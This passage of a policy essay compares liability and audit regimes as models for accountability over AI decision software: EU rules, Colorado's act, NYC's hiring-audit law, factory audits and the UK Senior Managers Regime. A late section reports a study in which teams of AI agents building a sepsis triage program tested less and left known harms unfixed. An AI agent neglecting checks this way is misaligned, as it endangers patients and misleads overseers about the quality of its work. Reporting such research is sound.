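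Australia's road-freight law is the nearest equivalent to the AI Act, because both give each company its own duties and rely on public authorities to enforce them. The freight law places a single broad duty on every firm to do what is reasonably practicable, whereas the AI Act lists tasks for each role. If two suppliers' tools discriminate only in combination, as in the example of the long-service and certificate tools, each supplier may have completed its list. The Act also gives the rejected applicant no claim for damages, though she can complain to a regulator, which can fine the company.

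### Product liability and the withdrawn directive

The new Product Liability Directive comes much closer to true chain liability. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. The maker of a defective component, an importer, or a company that substantially modifies the product can also be liable. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them (joint and several liability), and no contract can limit the claim.

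The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

Suppose a caller in France is having a stroke, and a clinic's software that went on the market in 2027 tells her to wait a week. She could claim against the software's maker without proving carelessness. If a defective language model inside the product caused the wrong advice, she could claim the whole loss from the model's developer instead. She would need another legal basis to sue the clinic, because a business that only uses a product is not its manufacturer.

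Like California's garment law, the directive makes several companies answer for the full loss regardless of fault, but it covers far fewer kinds of harm. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination alone, so the woman whose résumé was rejected overnight would have no claim under it, however defective the software was.

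The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal resembled the presumptions that scholars have proposed for joint employment, because it dealt with a claimant's lack of evidence, but it would not have made companies answer for one another. The Commission withdrew it after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree.

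### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The law firm Goodwin writes in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the new law drops the duties to assess a system's impact and maintain a risk-management framework, but the firm does not think it guts the original protections. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start date. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date as January 1, 2027, in *A view from DC* (2026).

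The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output, including a score or ranking, affects an important decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. A vendor must tell its customers about the system's intended uses, known limitations and significant updates. An employer that rejects someone must explain the system's role within 30 days and, if asked, name the product, its version and its developer. The applicant can also request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must consider the underlying evidence and not simply default to the system's output, so a recruiter who spends 48 seconds on each file would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

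California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which also start on January 1, are easier to avoid. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if the system replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having a reviewer who understands the output, considers other information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's law would still apply despite such a reviewer if the system's score influenced the result.

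Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties on notice, records and human review. A company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, although that provision expires in 2030. The law also exempts most hospitals and health insurers from these duties except in employment, so a patient whose insurer denies rehabilitation would gain little.

Applicants can still sue for discrimination under existing state law, and the new act adds that both the vendor and the employer may be liable. The court must divide fault between them. Suppose a jury awards an applicant $50,000 and finds the vendor 60 percent at fault and the employer 40 percent. If the vendor is bankrupt, she will probably collect only $20,000, because the act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. A California janitor whose employer, a contractor, is bankrupt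 could collect all his unpaid wages from the contractor's client.

The act also voids any contract term that makes one company cover another's liability for its own discrimination. A vendor cannot make its customers pay for its biased scoring rule, or be made to pay for an employer's biased job requirement. Companies may still buy insurance. Colorado already has a similar rule for construction contracts. *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* voids most terms that make one company pay for injuries caused by another's negligence. Lawmakers reasoned that companies responsible for their own actions would build better and work more safely.

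No wage law in the first table divides liability this way. Australia's franchisor law comes closest, because what the franchisor owes depends partly on its own conduct, but a liable franchisor may have to compensate the worker in full.

Business groups object to the cost and timing. The attorney general was still revising the detailed rules in October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw also complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. Without one, it is hard to tell whether small vendors would struggle to comply.

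### Platform workers hired through intermediaries

The European Union's Platform Work Directive restricts how delivery and ride-hailing platforms use AI and other automated systems to direct workers, and requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. A platform might try to avoid these duties by having a small subcontractor hire the riders, so Article 3 requires governments to give such riders the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. Their measures must include joint and several liability "where appropriate."

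That phrase leaves each government to decide how much liability to impose. ETUC (2026), the European trade union confederation, wants joint and several liability to cover the whole subcontracting chain and all of the workers' terms and conditions. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported in May that the German government was still drafting its law and considering whether to require direct employment. The law firm Littler found that several countries had not published a draft. If a government is late, a rider generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because EU directives bind only governments until national law puts them into effect.

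If a country adopts full joint liability, its law will resemble California's client-employer rule, with the platform as the client. The directive itself is less certain than that rule, and it protects only people who work through platforms, not job applicants, tenants or patients.

### Whole losses, contracts and prevention

| Law | Can the injured person claim the whole loss from one firm? | Can a contract undo the duty? | Does the duty reach the firm best able to prevent harm? |
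|---|---|---|---|
| California client-employer law | Yes, for wages | No, but the client can recover from the contractor | Usually, because the work is on the client's premises |
| California garment law | Yes, for wages | No | Yes, including the brand that sets the price |
| US hot goods ban | No, only the government can sue | Partly, because a written assurance can protect an honest buyer | Often, because a buyer can refuse the goods |
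| Australian franchisor law | Yes, if the franchisor is liable | No, but the franchisor can recover from the franchisee | Yes, if it has enough influence |
| Australian road-freight law | No, it relies on prosecution | No | Yes, including customers who set deadlines |
| EU AI Act | No | Mostly not, but a supplier can avoid some duties by ruling out high-risk uses | Vendor and deployer, but for separate tasks |
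| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, for injury, property damage and lost data | No | The software's makers, but not an ordinary deployer |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Generally not | No, and it voids indemnities for a firm's own discrimination | Vendor and deployer, with exceptions |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | The platform, if national law makes it liable |

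The right to claim the whole loss from one firm matters even when every firm can pay. In Colorado, a rejected applicant may have to help a court decide how much of the discrimination came from the vendor's scores and how much from the employer's cut-off. Under joint and several liability, the firms could settle that division between themselves after paying her.

Colorado's ban on indemnities makes more sense under a law that divides fault between firms than it would in the wage laws. A California janitor loses nothing if the cleaning contractor has promised to reimburse the restaurant, because he can collect from either. In Colorado, an indemnity could let a powerful vendor pass its share of the liability to its customers and lose its reason to fix the software. The ban prevents that, but it also stops a wealthy vendor from promising to pay a small employer's share, even though that promise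 might have been the applicant's only chance of collecting that share.

The wage laws mostly reach the company that sets the price or owns the premises. For AI, the company best able to prevent harm may be a model developer that the applicant and the employer have never heard of. Colorado exempts the maker of a component if somebody builds it into a decision system without the maker's actual knowledge. The exemption protects a developer that could not have foreseen the use, but it also gives developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. An Australian franchisor cannot rely on that kind of ignorance, because courts consider what it should have known.

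## Audits, enforceable agreements and named responsible managers

California's garment law makes a brand guarantee the wages of people who sew its clothes in that state, but most clothing sold in the United States is made abroad, where brands rely mainly on private inspection. A brand's supply contract includes a code of conduct on matters such as pay, working hours and fire exits, and an auditing company visits the factory to check whether it complies.

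One economic theory predicts that a firm will bring work in-house when a supplier's conduct could badly damage its reputation. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) point out in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that many brands instead kept the cheaper outside factories and added monitoring, which they often outsourced as well.

### What makes factory auditors report less

Short and colleagues analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company. They compared each factory's audits with one another, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, cannot explain the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

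| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8 percent fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6 percent more |
| The team includes both men and women, instead of only men | 7 percent more |
| The best-trained member has taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

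These differences are modest. When the factory pays for the audit, for example, the average number of violations reported falls from 6.5 to 5.9. But the study measures only how much auditors' reports vary, so it doesn't capture violations that every auditor misses. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under a respected standard that both conditions violated.

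Buyers told researchers that they chose an auditing company carefully but let it pick the individual auditors, which it did mainly by language and availability. Buyers could insist on better-trained teams and rotate the members at little expense.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment led by the economist Esther Duflo, researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

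An accurate report helps workers only if someone acts on it. In a companion study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure and when highly trained auditors took a cooperative approach.

### Rana Plaza and two binding agreements

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed five garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories under a code used by several European brands, but the code did not require them to assess the building's structure. Even a well-trained auditor paid by the buyer could have followed the code and missed the danger.

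The workers knew more than the auditors did, because cracks had appeared in the building the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed, but factory managers ordered the garment workers back inside. None of the factories had a union that could have supported workers who refused.

Within weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization in Florida, had already created the Fair Food Program, a similar arrangement for tomato pickers. Participating buyers include McDonald's and Walmart.

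| | Typical voluntary audit | Bangladesh Accord | Fair Food Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The brand or the factory | Brands fund inspections according to how much they buy, up to $500,000 a year each; factories pay for repairs, with help from brands if needed | Buyers pay a small premium on tomatoes, which goes to the workers; foundations have funded much of the monitoring |
| Who inspects? | An auditing company | Engineers working for the Accord, who publish their reports | A separate monitoring council, which interviews a large share of the workers and runs a complaint line |
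| What must the buyer do after a violation? | Whatever it chooses | Help make repairs affordable, and stop buying from a factory that refuses to make them | Stop buying from a farm that the council suspends |
| Who can enforce the buyer's promise? | Usually nobody outside the supply contract | The unions, through binding arbitration | The Coalition, through its contract with the buyer |

The Accord also tried to protect workers from losing jobs or wages because of enforcement. Brands agreed to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years, so they could not respond to a bad report by leaving the country. Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months.

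In 2016 the unions used their right to arbitration to bring cases against two brands, alleging that the companies had failed to make suppliers repair their factories on time or to help pay for the work. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

By 2018 the Accord covered about 1,600 factories, and its inspectors reported that roughly 85 percent of the hazards they first identified had been fixed. Many factories had missed their deadlines, though. The Fair Food Program reports that buyers have paid more than $30 million in premiums since 2011 and that its monitors have resolved more than 2,000 complaints.

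Both sets of figures come from the programs themselves and lack a comparison group. The Accord can be roughly compared with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival program that mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up without making unions parties to it. The Alliance reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs, so repairs on that scale did not depend on unions being able to take brands to arbitration. Expert inspection, published results and the threat of losing customers may have been enough while public attention was high. An enforceable contract probably matters more later, when attention has faded and a brand would rather not pay.

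### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City applied the audit model to AI in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio," which is each group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might lose a discrimination case. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not detect software that rejects people over fifty.

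Whether the law applies depends partly on employers' own judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the tool's score less weight than that, and publish no audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) takes its name from the result, in which outsiders who find no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or exempt from it.

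Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to research cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The reports covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications, though not all of that software falls under the law. Some employers stopped using automated tools because of the law, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

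In 83 percent of the published audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation, which can hide a disparity. Suppose 60 percent of white applicants pass, and so do 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is then 0.83. If another 20 Black applicants left the question blank and only five of them passed, the true ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

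Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such omissions could change the published ratios. In the worst case, where every unidentified applicant belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They concede that this is unlikely. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, 28 percent still could.

Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data rather than records of how the software treated real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too little data of its own. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will tend to favor no group even if the software does.

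The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same product. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seem to include results from the same analyses. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but it can hide what happens at any one company, much as pymetrics's overall figures hid disparities in particular jobs. A factory auditor visits the factory, but an employer can meet its duty in New York with an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

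City rules leave many other choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Testing the tool alone would miss discrimination that appears only when the tool is combined with the employer's cut-off or another vendor's product.

Even so, the audits did find disparities, and 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. An employer in New York only has to publish a bad ratio, whereas under the Accord a factory had to make repairs after a bad inspection report and the brand had to help.

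### Enforcement by the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective." DLA Piper reports that the department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

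The department relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. An applicant who knew about the law and suspected that software had rejected her would therefore still have had trouble complaining. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

These findings cover July 2023 to June 2025, and the department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement should produce more audits and more complete ones, but the law would still require employers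 only to disclose disparities, not to fix them.

### Who could play the unions' part?

An agreement like the Accord could cover hiring software. If 200 employers each paid $20,000 a year into a common fund, the fund would have $4 million a year to hire auditors, who would test the software on each employer's own applicants and publish the results. An employer would have to switch off a tool that failed until the vendor repaired it. The plan still lacks an organization that would take an employer to arbitration for leaving a failed tool on.

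Rejected applicants are poorly placed to organize. They rarely meet, cannot see how the software scored them, and move on once they find work. Garment workers, by contrast, share a building and can see the cracks in it. The *Mobley* collective has more than 15,000 members, but a court assembled it for one lawsuit and could break it up.

Unions that represent an employer's current staff have members, money and bargaining experience. They could demand access to audit results, and their members have a direct interest in tools that affect promotions and discipline. Their interest in outsiders who want the same jobs is weaker. Union leaders testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools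 affect employees. The testimony and the study may lead to new rules, but they do not give unions an enforceable contract.

Civil rights groups, tenant associations and patient groups are better suited to represent people whom an employer, landlord or insurer has turned away. A fair housing organization was a plaintiff in the case against CoreLogic, the tenant-screening company. Such groups can submit test applications that differ only in age or race, so they do not need to wait for a victim to notice the pattern. They could also sue a vendor and obtain a settlement that gives them enforceable rights to appoint an auditor and to return to court if the vendor does not repair faults.

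Enforceable agreements are hard to win because they require leverage. The Immokalee workers won theirs through years of boycotts and protests against well-known brands, and the Accord followed a disaster televised around the world. Software that wrongly rejects people produces no such footage, and surveys suggest that discrimination by an algorithm provokes somewhat less outrage than discrimination by a person. Large customers might apply pressure instead. Hopkins and colleagues expect AI suppliers to respond to collective demand, but employers would have to want fairer software enough to act together.

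### A senior manager who answers for a function

Someone inside a firm might have reason to act on an audit that finds problems, even if nobody outside can force the firm to. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The UK responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms.

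Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance. A written statement sets out what the manager is responsible for, and the bank must keep a map showing how it divides responsibilities among its managers. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if she failed to take the steps a reasonable person in her position would have taken. The original plan would have made managers prove they had taken such steps. Parliament removed that requirement in May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take them.

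In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by SABIS, a technology company in the same corporate group. SABIS relied on dozens of subcontractors. The system failed and customers could not reach their accounts. Some problems lasted for months. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the outsourcing. He had relied on assurances from SABIS that it was ready, without making sure that TSB properly checked them.

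An employer that accepts a vendor's claim that its software is unbiased is in a similar position to Abarca's. Under an equivalent rule, a named executive would have to show what she did to test that claim. She could not defend herself by saying that the vendor kept its methods secret, because a reasonable manager might have refused to buy the software on those terms.

Evidence that the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime changes behavior is encouraging but weak. When the Bank of England's supervisory arm reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' conduct. But firms have reasons to give their supervisor favorable answers, and regulators have penalized very few senior managers. No comparison shows whether banks with clearer responsibilities harmed fewer customers. The regime also costs money to run, and in July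 2025 the government announced plans to lighten it.

### What banks must keep when they outsource

Under UK rules that took effect in 2022, a bank that outsources work remains fully accountable for what its suppliers do. For important services, its contract must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier's records and premises. The bank must also know which subcontractors the supplier uses and have a tested plan for ending the arrangement.

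Many employers lack the right to inspect the hiring software they license. If a single employer demands that right, the vendor may prefer to lose the sale. But a vendor that sells to banks cannot refuse every bank in the country, so a rule that binds all of them gives each one bargaining power it would not have alone. A similar rule for employers could require every contract for screening software to let the customer test the product on its own applicants, receive notice of updates and keep a log.

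A right to inspect is little help to a customer who lacks the expertise to use it, such as a small credit union examining a global cloud company or a shop with forty employees examining a language model. European Union rules in force since January 2025 address this by letting supervisors oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It is too early to say how well this works.

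TSB's failure also shows that having outsourcing rules does not ensure that firms follow them. Earlier versions of the rules applied in 2018, and the bank had a contract, a supplier in its own corporate group and managers assigned to oversee the work.

### Registers of automated decisions

EU rules also require each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, so that supervisors can see which firms depend on the same supplier. Employers, landlords and insurers could keep similar registers of their automated decisions. If each entry listed the product, its version, the kind of decision and the manager responsible, a regulator who found a fault in one vendor's model could quickly warn everyone using it.

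A New York City law requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and the March 2026 report listed a record number. But City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) says the state comptroller found that the city still has no complete inventory. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. The longer list may mean that agencies use more AI, that they report it more honestly, or both.

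The city also lacks a formal process for handling public concerns about these systems. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due by June 2026, is supposed to create one and assess the tools' risks. City & State reported in August that the budget included six positions for the office, but the city had announced nothing more about its work.

Even a complete register can be hard to use. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers sometimes posted a new bias audit at the old web address, erasing the previous year's results. They recommend a central public collection, a standard format, and a ban on overwriting old audits. Those changes would let job applicants, or a group representing them, see whether a disparity had shrunk since the last audit.

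### Appeals that can change the outcome

A rejected applicant may be able to find out from a register which product scored her, but she also needs somebody who can reconsider the decision. The best evidence on appeals comes from health insurance, because patients already have a right to them. As the UnitedHealth lawsuit showed, Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. The research organization KFF found that insurers in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces reversed 44 percent of appealed denials in 2023. Patients there appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims.

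Many appeals succeed, but very few decisions are appealed. Sick people may not know they can appeal or may lack the energy to do it. A firm that relies on complaints will also learn little about the mistakes it makes with people who don't complain.

Medicare Advantage patients have to request the first appeal of a denial, but if the insurer upholds its decision, it must send the case to an outside reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. An employer could go further and review some rejections that nobody has appealed. Suppose it rejects 10,000 applicants and a recruiter rereads a random 200 of the files without seeing the applicants' scores. If ten of those people deserved an interview, the employer can estimate that it wrongly rejected about 500 overall, which it couldn't do from individual appeals alone.

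The reviewer also needs authority over the decision. A recruiter who can only ask the vendor to look again can offer the applicant an explanation at best, and needs the power to grant the interview to correct the mistake. To prevent the same mistake with later applicants, errors must also go to the named manager, who can change the cut-off or stop using the product.

### Why teams of AI agents check less

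Firms increasingly divide work among AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams lose track of responsibility as groups of people do.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27 of them. That alone would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

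In some runs one agent wrote the program alone, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same model, one of five from the AI company Anthropic. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest.

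Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest why the teams did worse. Agents in a team tested the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault was often outside their own part. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. That gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

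| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close the gap |
| Every coder is told it is personally responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| Manager writes a safety document for everyone | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
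| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any part of the program | Large improvement with most models, but uneven |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Most reliable |

The safety lead had both a duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it. Telling all eight coders that they were responsible gave everyone the duty but did not have the same effect. The document did not lead agents to test the whole program more often, so it seems to have worked differently, by making them more cautious within their own parts.

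The explanation held less well for the news task, where testing and fixing accounted for part of the gap for only one model. The study also covers only Anthropic's models and treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A program that catches more sepsis also treats more healthy people and costs more, so a hospital might reasonably prefer a different balance. AI agents do not pay fines or fear losing their jobs, so the results cannot show that naming a manager would improve a company staffed by people. The results apply more directly to a firm that lets a team of agents screen applicants or claims. Such a firm should assign one agent to check the whole system and keep a human manager answerable for whether that works.

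### When the named manager is only a person to blame

A company could respond to this by appointing a "head of responsible AI" with no staff, no budget and no say over what the company buys. If the software turned out to discriminate, the company could dismiss her and carry on. She would be a moral crumple zone, like the recruiter who approves 600 rejections a day. This is a real risk because boards usually decide who gets the title and may prefer someone they can spare.

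The UK regime reduces this risk in several ways. The regulator can refuse to approve a manager who lacks the standing to do the job. The map of responsibilities must cover the whole bank, and the chief executive has her own statement of responsibilities. A manager is liable only for failing to take reasonable steps, so she can defend herself with a record showing that she asked for a test and the board refused to pay for it, which is also evidence of the board's responsibility.

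The executive who can cancel the contract should be responsible for an employer's hiring software, because only she can act on what an audit finds. She needs access to the logs, money to test the product on the company's own applicants, and authority to switch it off. If she is personally liable but lacks those powers, she might collect reassuring paperwork from the vendor, as Abarca did from SABIS, or block useful software that she cannot check.

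The manager should be liable in addition to the firm, not instead of it. TSB paid a fine almost 600 times Abarca's, as well as £32.7 million in compensation to customers. If an employer could settle a discrimination claim by making a named manager liable in its place, it would have a strong reason to name one with little power. A rejected applicant gains more if the employer still owes her damages and the manager knows that he or she may have to explain why nobody tested the software.
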